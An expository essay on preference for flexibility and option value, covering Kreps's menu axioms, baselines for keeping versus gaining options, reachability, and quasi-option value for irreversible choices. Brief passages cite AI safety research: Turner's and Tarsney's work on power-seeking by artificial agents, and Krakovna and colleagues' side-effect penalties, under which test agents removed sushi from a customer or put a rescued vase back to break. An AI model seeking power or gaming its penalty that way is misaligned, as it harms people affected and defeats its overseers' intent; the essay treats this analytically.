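# Keeping existing options and acquiring new ones: what a preference for flexibility predicts

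## What counts as keeping an option, and what counts as gaining one?

A preference for flexibility is a tendency to rank a set of options at least as high as any smaller set inside it. A diner with this preference never minds when a restaurant adds dishes to its menu. Economists mostly treat the preference as a response to uncertainty, since someone who does not know what she will want next year has a reason to avoid deciding today. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, connect it with holding liquid assets such as cash and delaying irreversible investments.

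A person with such a reason can act on it by keeping the options she has or by acquiring new ones. She might decline to sell the family house, which takes no effort, or spend years earning a second degree. Which of these the theory predicts depends on what "keeping" and "gaining" mean, and that is less obvious than it looks.

### Options and menus

An *option* is an outcome or course of action that an agent, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, can choose. A *menu* is a set of options from which the agent will later choose one. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how people rank menus and showed under what conditions someone who prefers larger menus behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes. *Value uncertainty* is being unsure how good one's options are by one's present or future values.

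*Dynamic choice*, a set of lecture slides, compares a restaurant that serves pizza, pasta and salad with one that serves only pizza and pasta and another that serves only salad. A diner who doesn't know what she will want has reason to book the restaurant that serves all three. But if she expects to be tempted by pizza when she should eat salad, she may prefer the restaurant that serves only salad, in which case she does not have a preference for flexibility.

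An option is *available* if the agent could take it now, and *reachable* if some course of action would lead to it. Flying passengers is available to a qualified pilot but at best reachable for a school-leaver.

O is today's menu, and R(a) is the menu the agent will have after act a. The agent keeps the options in both menus, acquires those only in R(a), and gives up those only in O. One act can involve all three. For example, a baker can bake in her shop, let the flat above it, or retire on her savings. She sells the building and spends the proceeds on a van. Now she can sell bread at markets, make deliveries, or retire on her savings, so she has kept one option, acquired two and given up two.

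Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most real choices have this mixed character, with each act foreclosing something that another would have left open. Tarsney counts one position as conferring at least as much power as another if the agent could bring about from the first everything it could bring about from the second (strictly, every probability distribution over outcomes). This definition compares the results of two acts without needing information about what the agent has today. Classifying an option as "kept" or "gained" does require a reference point, which somebody has to choose.

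### Acts that nobody can undo

An *irreversible act* removes an option that the agent cannot restore, or can restore only at prohibitive cost, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) works out the degrees for a software agent that shops online. Every step costs 1, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs 10. The agent can undo putting an item in the cart at a cost of 1, by removing the item or, if it sold out before reaching the cart, by searching again.

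How hard an order is to undo depends on whether the item has shipped. If it hasn't, the agent can get back to a full cart by cancelling, searching and adding the item again, which uses 3 units of its budget. If it has, getting back uses at least 12 units. It uses more if the item sells out while the agent is trying to add it, because the agent must then search again, and this can happen any number of times. So an agent with a budget of 5 cannot undo a shipped order. An agent with a budget of 20 may succeed, but no finite budget guarantees it.

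### Leaving alone and keeping up

An agent can preserve some options just by not destroying them. A vase, for example, stays usable as long as nobody knocks it over. Other options lapse unless the agent maintains them. A nurse loses her registration if she doesn't pay the annual fee, and a spare room eventually becomes unusable if the owner neglects the roof.

An observer can't easily tell keeping an option from gaining one, because in both cases the agent gives up something now to have more options later. The difference is whether the agent already has the option. That test gives a clear answer only once we've decided what to compare the agent's set of options with.

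### The baseline

The *baseline* is the situation an observer compares against when counting options lost or gained. One candidate is today's menu, O. Another is N (for "no action," as in the table), the menu the agent would have later if it did not act.

The two baselines differ only when the available options would change by themselves, either because an option on today's menu would lapse or because a new one would arrive.

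| Act | On today's menu (O)? | There after inaction (N)? | There after the act? | Against today's menu, the act | Against inaction, the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a vase on its shelf | yes | yes | yes | keeps | keeps |
| Breaking the vase | yes | yes | no | gives up | gives up |
| Renewing a registration | yes | no | yes | keeps | acquires |
| Letting the registration lapse | yes | no | no | gives up | changes nothing |
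| Waiting for a pension | no | yes | yes | acquires | keeps |
| Signing the pension away | no | yes | no | changes nothing | gives up |
| Learning a language | no | no | yes | acquires | acquires |

In ordinary speech, people usually compare with the options someone has today, so they say that the nurse keeps her registration. But they also say that someone who signs away a future pension has lost something, and there they are comparing with what that person would have had by doing nothing.

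Neither baseline is safe to apply mechanically. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, while trying to stop software agents from doing needless damage. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect reward, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from a baseline. One version of the penalty measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the environment, averaged over all states. It counts only reductions in reachability, so it discourages losing options but neither discourages nor rewards gaining them. Another version also penalises making states easier to reach.

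In one test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square. When the baseline was the starting situation, two of the three kinds of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent preserved the dish and left the customer hungry. The agent did not do this when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing, because the customer would have eaten the sushi in that case.

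Comparing outcomes with inaction caused a different problem in a test with a vase that would fall off the belt and break. The agent earned a reward for rescuing the vase, but under several of the penalties it then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step alone, instead of doing nothing from the beginning. Doing nothing can still be a strange standard, because a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, and spilling coffee over the seats would incur no penalty when compared with a crash.

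### Why reachable outcomes never grow

There is a deeper difficulty with the idea of gaining options. Take an environment that is fixed and deterministic, meaning that its rules never change and each act has exactly one result in each situation. An agent in situation s performs act a and arrives in situation s′. From s′, some further series of acts would lead to outcome x. Then x was reachable from s all along: the agent had only to perform a and follow it with that series. The same reasoning covers every outcome reachable from s′, so along any path

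Reach(s₀) ⊇ Reach(s₁) ⊇ Reach(s₂) ⊇ …

where Reach(s) is the set of outcomes reachable from s. Each step leaves the set as it was or shrinks it. Earning a fortune does not add a yacht to the outcomes someone can reach, because a person who is able to earn the fortune could reach the yacht before she started.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a counterpart for long-run behaviour. If an agent can be sure of getting from s to s′, every long-run pattern of states available to it at s′ was already available at s. This may not hold when reaching s′ depends on chance. A woman with a lottery ticket cannot guarantee herself a house, but she can once the ticket wins. Winning expands the set of outcomes she can guarantee, although the house was always possible. An agent may also discover a route it did not know about, which expands the set of states it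 believes it can reach without changing the actual set.

So in a fixed, deterministic world, acquiring an option must mean making an outcome available immediately, or at least quicker or easier to reach, since an unreachable outcome cannot become reachable. Where chance plays a part, it can also mean making the outcome more likely.

Speed is the easiest of these to quantify. Krakovna and colleagues score an outcome as γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to it by the quickest sure route and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, an outcome ten steps away scores about 0.35. After eight steps of preparation, it is two steps away and scores 0.81. With γ at 1, it scores 1 both times, so the preparation doesn't change the score. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) also treats reachability as a matter of degree. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores anything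 other than time that must be given up to reach the outcome. The recovery budgets in the shopping example show how to count these other losses. In Tarsney's framework, which covers likelihood, an agent gains power when it can bring about some outcome with a greater probability of success than before.

Under Turner's measure of power, an agent can gain power without being able to reach any new states. Power is roughly the average reward per step that an agent could secure from a given state if its goals were drawn at random. For example, an agent might start at the entrance to a corridor of five forced steps that ends in a hall with many doors. If power in the hall is 0.8, a random state is worth 0.5 on average, and γ is 0.9, Turner's formula for such delays puts power at the entrance at about 0.68. Walking down the corridor raises it to 0.8, although the agent could already reach every room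 beyond the hall from the entrance. When rewards are independent across states and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, power reaches its maximum possible value only where the agent can get to any state in a single step and stay there.

Two writers can therefore agree on the facts and still describe the same act in opposite ways. Someone saving for a house deposit is gaining an option if options are the choices available now, but only keeping one if options are the outcomes the person can still reach.

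### Three cases

A medical student who puts off choosing a specialty keeps her options by waiting. She could enter training in surgery, psychiatry or radiology today, and she still can next year. She has gained no new option, whichever baseline an observer uses. But she will finish training in any specialty a year later than if she had started today. If one of the programmes stops taking applicants in the meantime, she also loses that option by waiting.

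Someone who learns Portuguese gains options compared with both what she had before and what she would have had if she did nothing. A job in a Lisbon office that works in Portuguese was not available to her before, and would not have become available without the lessons. It was reachable, because she was capable of learning the language, and the lessons made it immediately available. Once she speaks Portuguese, an hour of conversation a week keeps an option she already has. Compared with doing nothing, that practice counts as gaining an option, because her fluency would otherwise fade.

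Keeping an option also differs from using it. A job-seeker whose offer expires tonight uses the option if she accepts, and probably gives up other jobs by doing so. To keep the option, she would have to persuade the employer to hold the post for another week, perhaps in return for a salary concession. If she lets the offer expire, she has lost an option relative to today's menu but not relative to inaction. Whether the extra week is worth the concession depends on what she might learn in that week and how much it would matter, not on which baseline is used.

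### Three prizes

We can put numbers on these questions with a small example. An agent will later choose one of three prizes, A, B and C. Its utility for each prize is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and is independent of its utilities for the other two. The agent will learn all three utilities before it chooses a prize, but it must decide now which prizes will be on the menu.

The agent learns its utilities before it chooses, so it can take whichever prize on the menu turns out best, and it values the menu at the utility it expects from that prize. If it had to choose before learning its utilities, it would gain nothing from a second prize, because all three look alike in advance.

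Suppose the agent holds all three prizes and is considering an act that would destroy C. Sparing C would be preservation. If the agent instead held only A and B and could add C, adding it would be acquisition. In both cases it chooses between the same two menus, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Now suppose it holds all three, but C will lapse unless it pays a fee. Paying counts as preserving C if the baseline is today's menu, and as acquiring C if the baseline is the menu the agent would have if it did nothing. The choice is still between {A, B} and {A, B, C}.

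## Does a preference for flexibility favour keeping options or gaining them?

The economic theory of flexibility starts from axioms about how an agent ranks menus such as {A, B} and {A, B, C}.

### Kreps's axioms

Kreps considers an agent who can compare any two menus and who ranks M above K whenever she ranks M above N and N above K. He then imposes two axioms.

Even someone certain of her future tastes satisfies *monotonicity*, another name for the preference for flexibility. If she knows that she will want steak, {steak, salad} is exactly as good to her as {steak}. She judges each menu by its best item, so combining two menus never gives her anything better than the better of the two. Kreps also allows an agent to rank {steak, salad} strictly above both {steak} and {salad}, which is possible only if she is unsure which dish she will want.

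The other axiom concerns redundant options. If adding K to M brings nothing, then adding K to M together with L brings nothing either. Suppose a diner is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, burger}. Presumably she never expects to want the burger more than the steak. That will still be true if the restaurant adds salad, so she should also be indifferent between {steak, salad} and {steak, burger, salad}. (The term for this axiom in *Closure operators* (2022) is "ordinal submodularity".)

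In Kreps's setting the agent takes only one item from the menu, so a pair of shoes has to be listed as its own item. If we overlook this, the redundancy axiom can look wrong for things that work together, because a left shoe is useless alone but useful to someone who already has the right one.

Kreps proved that, when there are finitely many items, an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a formula of this kind reproduces her ranking:

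V(M) = Σₛ p(s) · max u(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in M

Each *state* s is one way her tastes might turn out, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the utility of item x in that state. V(M) is the utility she expects if she learns her tastes first and then takes the best item on the menu. Suppose a diner has a 60 per cent chance of wanting steak and a 40 per cent chance of wanting salad, and that a dish gives her a utility of 10 if she wants it and 2 if she doesn't. Then V({steak}) is 6.8, V({salad}) is 5.2, and V({steak, salad}) is 10.

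The states are part of the description of the agent, so nobody observes them directly, and nobody can work out their probabilities from her choice of menus. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, shows that if we change the probability of a state and rescale its utilities to compensate, every menu keeps its value. A 40 per cent chance of gaining 8 from having salad on the menu adds 3.2 to the menu's value, and so does a 10 per cent chance of gaining 32. We therefore can't tell from the diner's choice of restaurant whether she will probably want salad or would want it very badly.

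Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show that an agent's choice of menu and her later choices from it together pin down both the probabilities and the utilities. One of their axioms is that if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option. In their words, "availability per se is not desirable". The axiom is restrictive because people may also like having a choice for its own sake, which *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* treats as a separate reason for liking larger menus. An agent with that motive could pay for options that she is certain never to use.

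### A ranking with no prices and no starting point

Kreps's theory compares menus already on offer. It contains no price, no baseline and no act by which the agent gets one menu instead of another.

In the example with three prizes, {A, B} is worth 2/3 and {A, B, C} is worth 3/4. The difference, 1/12, is the *marginal option value* of C to an agent that has A and B. If we measure costs in the same units as utility, 1/12 is the most that the agent would pay either to stop someone destroying C or to add C if it held only A and B. If protecting C costs 0.02 and adding it costs 0.2, the agent will protect C when it has it but won't buy C when it doesn't. This prediction comes from the difference between the two costs, not from the axioms.

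Gaining an option and keeping one are still worth the same when chance is introduced. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, studies acts whose resulting menu depends on uncertain events. This is closer to real life, where people can fail courses and precautions don't always work. Suppose a course gives the agent a 60 per cent chance of adding C to {A, B}, and a precaution cuts the risk of losing C from 60 per cent to zero. Both raise the probability of having C by 60 percentage points, so both are worth 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.05.

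The axioms alone don't predict whether an agent will concentrate on keeping its options or on gaining new ones. An agent that values every option would like to do both, if it could do so without giving anything up.

That comparison involves a single prize, however. If an agent already holds A, B and C, the prize it might lose is C and the prize it might gain is a further one, D. The theory predicts something about this case only after an addition to Kreps's framework.

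### Measuring how much an option adds

A ranking puts menus in order but doesn't give the distances between them. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) discusses an agent who has three items to consider and prefers longer menus to shorter ones. We could score each menu by its number of items, n, or by n² or n/(n + 1), since all three scores put the menus in the same order.

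Scores that rank menus in the same order can differ in how much each item adds. If the score is n, the number of items on the menu, the third item adds as much as the second. If it is n², the third item adds more than the second (5 against 3), and if it is n/(n + 1), the third item adds less (1/12 against 1/6). The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one score to another, so we cannot use it to determine whether additional options become less valuable as the menu grows.

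Dekel and colleagues extend the theory by allowing menus to include lotteries, such as a coin toss between steak and salad. Their main purpose was to identify the agent's possible future tastes, which Kreps's theory does not determine. In their example, two quite different lists of possible tastes both produce the preference for longer menus, but lotteries make it possible to tell the lists apart. They offer the agent a menu containing item 1 and a coin toss between items 2 and 3, and ask whether she would like to add a coin toss between items 1 and 2. On one list of tastes she would never have a use for the new toss, but the other list includes a taste for which it is the best thing on the menu, so she would want to add it.

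The general result is that only one set of possible tastes fits the agent's ranking, as long as each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, though this needs a technical qualification when there are infinitely many possible tastes. The theorem also allows for tastes that make the agent want fewer options.

To get a score that adds up across states, as V does, Dekel and colleagues assume *independence*. If the agent prefers menu M to menu N, she should also prefer a coin toss between M and any menu K to one between N and K, because the two tosses differ only when the coin gives her M or N. In a later correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed that the additive result also needs a stronger continuity axiom than the original paper used.

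Once we assume independence, the distances between menus are meaningful because we can test them by asking the agent whether it would rather have {A, B, C} for certain or a coin toss between {A, B} and {A, B, C, D}. If it prefers the certain menu, losing C matters more to it than gaining D.

### Why a loss costs more than a gain brings

Let D be a fourth prize just like the others, with a utility that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and is independent of the rest. Compare two coin tosses:

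- The *uneven toss* gives the agent {A, B} on heads and {A, B, C, D} on tails.
- The *even toss* gives it {A, B, C} on heads and {A, B, D} on tails.

Once the agent has learned its utilities, it can plan which prize to take on heads and which on tails. In the uneven toss it might plan to take A on heads and C on tails. The even toss offers the same lottery, since the agent can take C on heads and A on tails. The even toss can match every other plan too, because whatever the agent would take from the four-prize menu is on at least one of the three-prize menus, and the other contains both A and B. The even toss also offers an equal chance of C and D, which the uneven toss cannot offer because {A, B} contains neither.

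So the even toss offers every lottery that the uneven toss does and one more, and monotonicity implies that it is at least as good:

V({A, B, C}) + V({A, B, D}) ≥ V({A, B}) + V({A, B, C, D})

Rearranging this shows that D adds at least as much to {A, B} as to {A, B, C}. C and D are interchangeable, so C adds the same amount to {A, B} as D does, and the agent would lose that amount if C disappeared. Losing C therefore lowers the value of {A, B, C} by at least as much as gaining D raises it. Dekel and colleagues use the same rearrangement of coin tosses in a footnote to show that their axioms imply Kreps's redundancy axiom.

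The chance that all n prizes have utilities below x is xⁿ, so the best of them has an expected utility of V = n/(n + 1).

| Prizes held | Value of the menu | Cost of losing one | Benefit of gaining one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.0076 |

An agent with three prizes would lose 1/12 if one disappeared and gain 1/20 if it got another. For an agent with n prizes, the loss is (n + 2)/n times the gain. The loss is therefore twice the gain for an agent with two prizes, but only 20 per cent larger for an agent with ten, so the case for concentrating on keeping options is strongest for agents that have few of them.

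The difference arises because a third prize is more likely than a fourth to be the best one available, and is better by a larger margin when it is. The third prize matters only if it is better than the other two, which happens a third of the time, and it is then better than the runner-up by 1/4 on average. A fourth prize is better than the other three only a quarter of the time, and then by 1/5 on average.

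The agent's possible gains are also limited, because the menu can never be worth more than 1, however many prizes of this kind the agent collects. An agent with three prizes therefore has at most 1/4 left to gain. If two of its three prizes disappeared, it would lose exactly 1/4, which is more than it could gain from any number of new prizes.

This result doesn't depend on *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The agent here weighs losses and gains equally, and the loss is bigger. An offer to swap C for D would separate the two explanations. A loss-averse agent would tend to refuse, since giving up C would hurt more than getting D would please. Kreps's agent wouldn't care either way, because {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are both worth 3/4 and it has no attachment to the prizes it already owns. This difference matters when interpreting laboratory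 experiments in which people cling to options.

The gap between loss and gain can also be zero. Suppose a doctor has three antidotes to four equally likely poisons, and each antidote works against only one poison. Losing one lowers her chance of having the right antidote by 25 percentage points, and acquiring the fourth raises it by the same amount. Having one option reduces the value of adding another only to the extent that the two overlap, meaning that both would improve on the rest of the menu in the same state. Two identical copies of a prize overlap completely, so it makes no difference whether someone has one copy or two.

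Marginal value can also fall without uncertainty about values. Barberà and Grodal (2026), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, consider an agent who knows how much she likes each option but isn't sure which will still be available when she chooses. Suppose a job-seeker has an offer worth 10 to her, with a 90 per cent chance of still being open when she decides. That offer alone has an expected value of 9. A second offer worth 8, with an independent 90 per cent chance of staying open, adds 0.72, because she will need it only if the first is gone. A third offer worth 6, with the same independent chance, adds 0.054.

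### When the new option is better

The argument for keeping options relied on C and D being interchangeable. Suppose instead that D's utility is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, while A, B and C still range from 0 to 1.

Half the time D is worth more than 1, so it beats every other prize and is worth 1.5 on average. The other half of the time D is like the other prizes, so the agent has the best of four ordinary prizes, worth 0.8 on average. The menu of four is therefore worth (1.5 + 0.8)/2 = 1.15, compared with 0.75 for the original three. Gaining D adds 0.40, nearly five times what losing C would take away.

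A prize less good than this can also reverse the result. If D's utility ranges from 0 to about 1.14, gaining D adds as much value as losing C removes, so the asymmetry disappears when the new prize's ceiling is about 14 per cent higher than that of the old ones. A prize with a lower ceiling than the old ones strengthens the asymmetry. If D's utility ranges from 0 to 0.5, gaining D adds only about 0.003.

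Whether a real agent should favour keeping options or gaining them therefore depends on how the options it lacks compare with those it has. If it has already picked the best options within reach, the rest will tend to be worse, so keeping should matter more. For a school-leaver, gaining should matter more, because many of the careers that training would open to her are better than the jobs she could take today.

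Acquiring an option also changes the value of keeping the others. Before the agent has D, the prize that ranges up to 2, losing C would lower the menu's value by 0.083. Once the agent has D, losing C would lower it by only 0.025, because D would usually be the better choice. If the agent had to give up C to get D, it would do so, since {A, B, D} is worth 1.125, more than {A, B, C}. A preference for flexibility can thus lead an agent to destroy an option, even irreversibly, to get a better one. The calculation assumes that the agent learns its utilities before the final choice from the menu. It does not cover what the agent might learn before giving up C, which is a question about irreversible choices in general.

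### The pessimist

Kreps's formula averages over the agent's possible tastes. Dekel and colleagues mention an agent who instead judges a menu by the worst utility it might yield, and they note that Kreps's axioms exclude her.

Suppose a traveller will see the weather and then pick one thing to carry. An umbrella is worth 1 in rain and 0 in sunshine, a sun hat is worth the reverse, and a book is worth 0 in both. If each set is valued by its result in the worst weather for that set, {book} is worth 0. {book, umbrella} is also worth 0 because the sun might shine, and {book, hat} is worth 0 because it might rain. But {book, umbrella, hat} is worth 1.

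The redundancy axiom fails here, because adding the umbrella to {book} adds no value, but adding it to {book, hat} adds 1. The asymmetry between losses and gains also reverses, although the umbrella and the hat are interchangeable. With a book and an umbrella, the traveller would lose nothing by losing the umbrella and would gain 1 by getting a hat. Once she has the hat as well, she would lose 1 by losing either item. Her reason to complete the set is therefore as strong as her later reason to keep it complete. A traveller who thought rain and sunshine equally likely, and took the average, would value each of these changes at 0.5.

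In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon (2018) prove that every score that respects monotonicity is the score of some agent who is pessimistic in this extreme way about her own future tastes.

With finitely many items, a simple construction shows why. For any score V that never falls when a menu grows, we can define one state for each menu K. In that state, every item in K is worth V(K), and every item outside K is worth the top value, which is the score of the menu containing all items. An agent holding menu M then gets V(K) if K contains all of M, and the top value otherwise. Since V never falls as menus grow, her worst case is the state for M itself, where she gets V(M).

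Monotonicity means only that an agent never minds extra options, so it doesn't determine whether an option becomes more or less valuable as the menu grows. To conclude that the option's value falls or stays the same, we must also assume that the agent averages over its possible tastes. We therefore can't tell from monotonicity alone whether an agent would fight harder to keep an option or to gain one.

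### Temptation and the effort of choosing

The diner who expects pizza to tempt her would rather have fewer options. In the model of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), as *Dynamic choice* presents it, a menu M is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both ranging over the items in M

where u measures how good an item is in the agent's calm judgement and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 1, and pizza has u = 6 and v = 4. Then {salad} is worth 10 and {pizza} is worth 6. On the menu {salad, pizza}, the diner still chooses salad, because 10 + 1 is more than 6 + 4, but the menu is worth only 11 − 4 = 7. Resisting the pizza costs her 3. She would pay up to 3 to have the pizza taken off the menu, and if it wasn't there she would refuse a free offer to add it.

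Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with *set betweenness*, the assumption that an agent never ranks the combination of two menus above the better one or below the worse one. This rules out the preference of Kreps's diner, who likes {steak, salad} more than either dish alone. Dekel and colleagues point out that it also rules out some plausible cases of temptation. For example, one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. Someone who fears both cravings may consider the combined menu worse than either.

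Their framework allows for this, because it includes *negative* states, in which the agent would rather have less to choose from, as well as *positive* ones, in which she wants more. But without further axioms, a theory with both kinds of state can reproduce any ranking of menus. *Closure operators* proves this, and also proves that 14 states are always enough when there are three items. To predict that an agent will seek options of either kind, we need some reason to think that the negative states don't matter much.

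*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines an agent who sometimes cannot compare two menus and who leaves its options open whenever it is in doubt. Under the usual independence and continuity axioms, even the slightest indecision forces such an agent to prefer flexibility everywhere, so it cannot also want a smaller menu to avoid temptation. This preference favours gaining options as much as keeping them, because the agent prefers the larger menu whether it already has that menu or would have to acquire it.

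Another reason to dislike large menus is the effort of choosing from them. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, models an agent who values a menu's contents in the ordinary way and then subtracts the effort of thinking about what to choose. Suppose, in the example with prizes, that the effort of considering each prize lowers the menu's value by 0.06. With three prizes, dropping one would save 0.06 in effort but lose 0.083 in prize value, so the agent keeps all three. Adding a fourth would gain 0.05 in prize value but take 0.06 in effort, so the agent turns it down even if it is free.

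## When is it worth paying to avoid an irreversible loss?

An agent that destroys an option can't use what it later learns about how good that option was. In the 1970s, economists worked out what this implies for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, start from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. A planner who does this replaces each uncertain value with its average and chooses the plan with the highest total.

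Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages is too quick to act irreversibly if she will learn more later. Claude Henry reached the same result in the same year. An agent that expects to learn should therefore be more willing than this planner to avoid an irreversible act, even if the agent doesn't dislike risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, state the result for a risk-neutral society, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome.

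### A plot of wild land

Suppose a town owns a plot of wild land. Building on it now would bring in 2 this year and 10 next year, and nobody could undo it. If the town waits, it gets nothing this year, but next year it can either build and receive 10 or keep the land wild. The wild land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chance, depending on how much the residents come to care about it.

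If the town will learn nothing before next year, it has to value wild land at 9, the average of 0 and 18. That is less than the 10 it would get from building next year, so it would build then anyway. Preserving the land this year is therefore worth 10 and building now is worth 12, so the town should build now.

Now suppose the town will learn the value of the wild land before it decides next year. Half the time the value will be 0, and the town will build and receive 10. The other half it will be 18, and the town will keep the land wild. Preserving the land this year is now worth 14 on average, which is more than 12, so the town should preserve it.

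The prospect of learning raised the value of preserving from 10 to 14 and left the value of building at 12. The increase of 4 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of not acting irreversibly that comes from being able to learn before deciding. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) relates quasi-option value to the value of information. The 4 is the value of the information if the town preserves the land, since a town that has already built can't use it.

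Hanemann shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Without learning, the town would build and get 12. With learning, it would preserve and get 14, so it should pay at most 2 for a study that reveals the answer. The other 2 of the quasi-option value only offsets how much less preserving is worth than building without learning. Information is never worth more in the whole decision than it is to an agent that preserves, because only preserving lets the agent use it.

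### When to build anyway

The town's choice depends on how much it gives up by waiting. The table varies only the income that building would bring in this year.

| Income this year from building | Build now | Preserve, without learning | Preserve, with learning | Best choice with learning | Most the town should pay to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 | preserve | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 14 | preserve | 2 |
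| 4 | 14 | 10 | 14 | either | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 14 | build | 0 |

The quasi-option value is 4 in every row, because this year's income from building doesn't affect the value of land that the town preserves. A planner who works with averages would build for any income above 0, but one who expects to learn would require more than 4. At 6, building is right even though it is irreversible and the town will soon know whether it was a mistake. In general, an agent should avoid an irreversible act when the quasi-option value is larger than the advantage the act would have without learning.

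### What has to be true

The result depends on the cost of undoing the building. Suppose the town could build now and clear the land next year if wild land turned out to be worth 18. If clearing cost nothing, building now would be worth 16, since the town would collect this year's income and still choose freely next year. If clearing cost 4, building now would be worth 14, the same as preserving. The town should therefore preserve only if clearing costs more than 4. At 8 or more, clearing would never be worthwhile, so building would be as irreversible as in the original example.

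The agent must also be able to learn. The OECD lists this as a separate condition in its guidance on quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. An agent that will never find out how good its options are gains no quasi-option value by keeping them, though it may have other reasons to keep them.

Waiting for information is useful only if it arrives before the next decision. If the town has only a 50 per cent chance of getting its answer by next year, the quasi-option value falls to 2, and the town might as well build now.

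The answer must also be able to change what the town does. Suppose wild land will be worth either 8 or 10. The average is still 9, but neither value would make the land worth more than building, so the quasi-option value is zero. If the land will be worth 5 or 13, the quasi-option value is 1.5, which is less than the income of 2 the town would give up. Preserving becomes worthwhile when the two possible values are further apart than 4 and 14.

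Finally, the information has to be accurate enough to act on. A survey that is right 70 per cent of the time would have a quasi-option value of 1.3, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time would have a value of 2.2. The town should wait only for the more accurate survey.

All this assumes that the town learns by waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning", because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, and they note that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed it. But sometimes people learn only by acting. Suppose the town could discover what wild land is worth only by building on a tenth of the plot and watching how residents react. If values are proportional to area, building on that tenth is worth 1.2. The rest is worth nine-tenths of 14, or 12.6, because the town can decide what to do with it after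 learning what wild land is worth. The total is 13.8, compared with 12 for building on the whole plot and 10 for leaving it all wild. In this case, the prospect of learning is a reason to build on a small part of the land, even though building is irreversible.

An agent that can keep learning also has to decide when to stop. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, model a decision-maker, such as an animal or a robot, that must travel to one of two rewards. It knows the value of one and receives a series of noisy readings of the other. After j readings, the next one can raise the expected reward by at most

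σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the typical size of the error in a reading. This is 0.28σ after the first reading but only 0.04σ after the tenth. If waiting for each reading costs 0.05σ, and reaching either reward costs nothing, no further waiting can be worthwhile after the eighth. The gain from a reading is largest when the two rewards look equally good. Delay therefore pays best when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and waiting is cheap, which is also what Wang and colleagues found in their simulations.

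### Deciding how much to keep

So far, the town has chosen between building on the whole plot and leaving all of it undeveloped, except in the experiment with a tenth of the land. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions change when any level of development is possible. The town must then decide how much land to leave undeveloped, and better information doesn't always favour leaving more.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies an agent who makes one decision before receiving information and another afterwards. He asks how the first decision changes if the information will be better. One source of information is better than another if every possible user, whatever her aims, would be at least as well off with it as with the other.

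In an all-or-nothing choice, an agent who would choose the flexible act with poor information would still choose it with better information. Better information cannot lower the value of the flexible act, and it does not change the value of the irreversible act, because that act leaves nothing to decide afterwards.

Epstein then considers a planner who can pave any part of her farmland this year and more of it next year, but cannot turn a road back into a field. He proves that the better her information will be next year, the less she should pave this year. An extra field matters to her later only if the news makes her wish she had paved less. If two reports would both lead her to pave more, being able to tell them apart does not affect how much she should pave this year.

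The result changes for someone deciding how much of her wealth to save. She can't recover money she has spent, while saving leaves her with more choices. Epstein shows that whether better information makes her save more depends on her *relative risk aversion*, which measures how much she dislikes bets on a given proportion of her wealth. Someone whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving what she spends. She refuses the bet if her relative risk aversion is above 1 and accepts it if it is below 1.

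Suppose she has 100 to spend over three periods, values each period equally and earns no interest between the first and the second. In the second period, she divides her savings between spending and an investment that will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. She may or may not find out which before she divides them. Epstein's formulas then give these amounts of saving in the first period:

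| Relative risk aversion | Saves if she won't find out | Saves if she will find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

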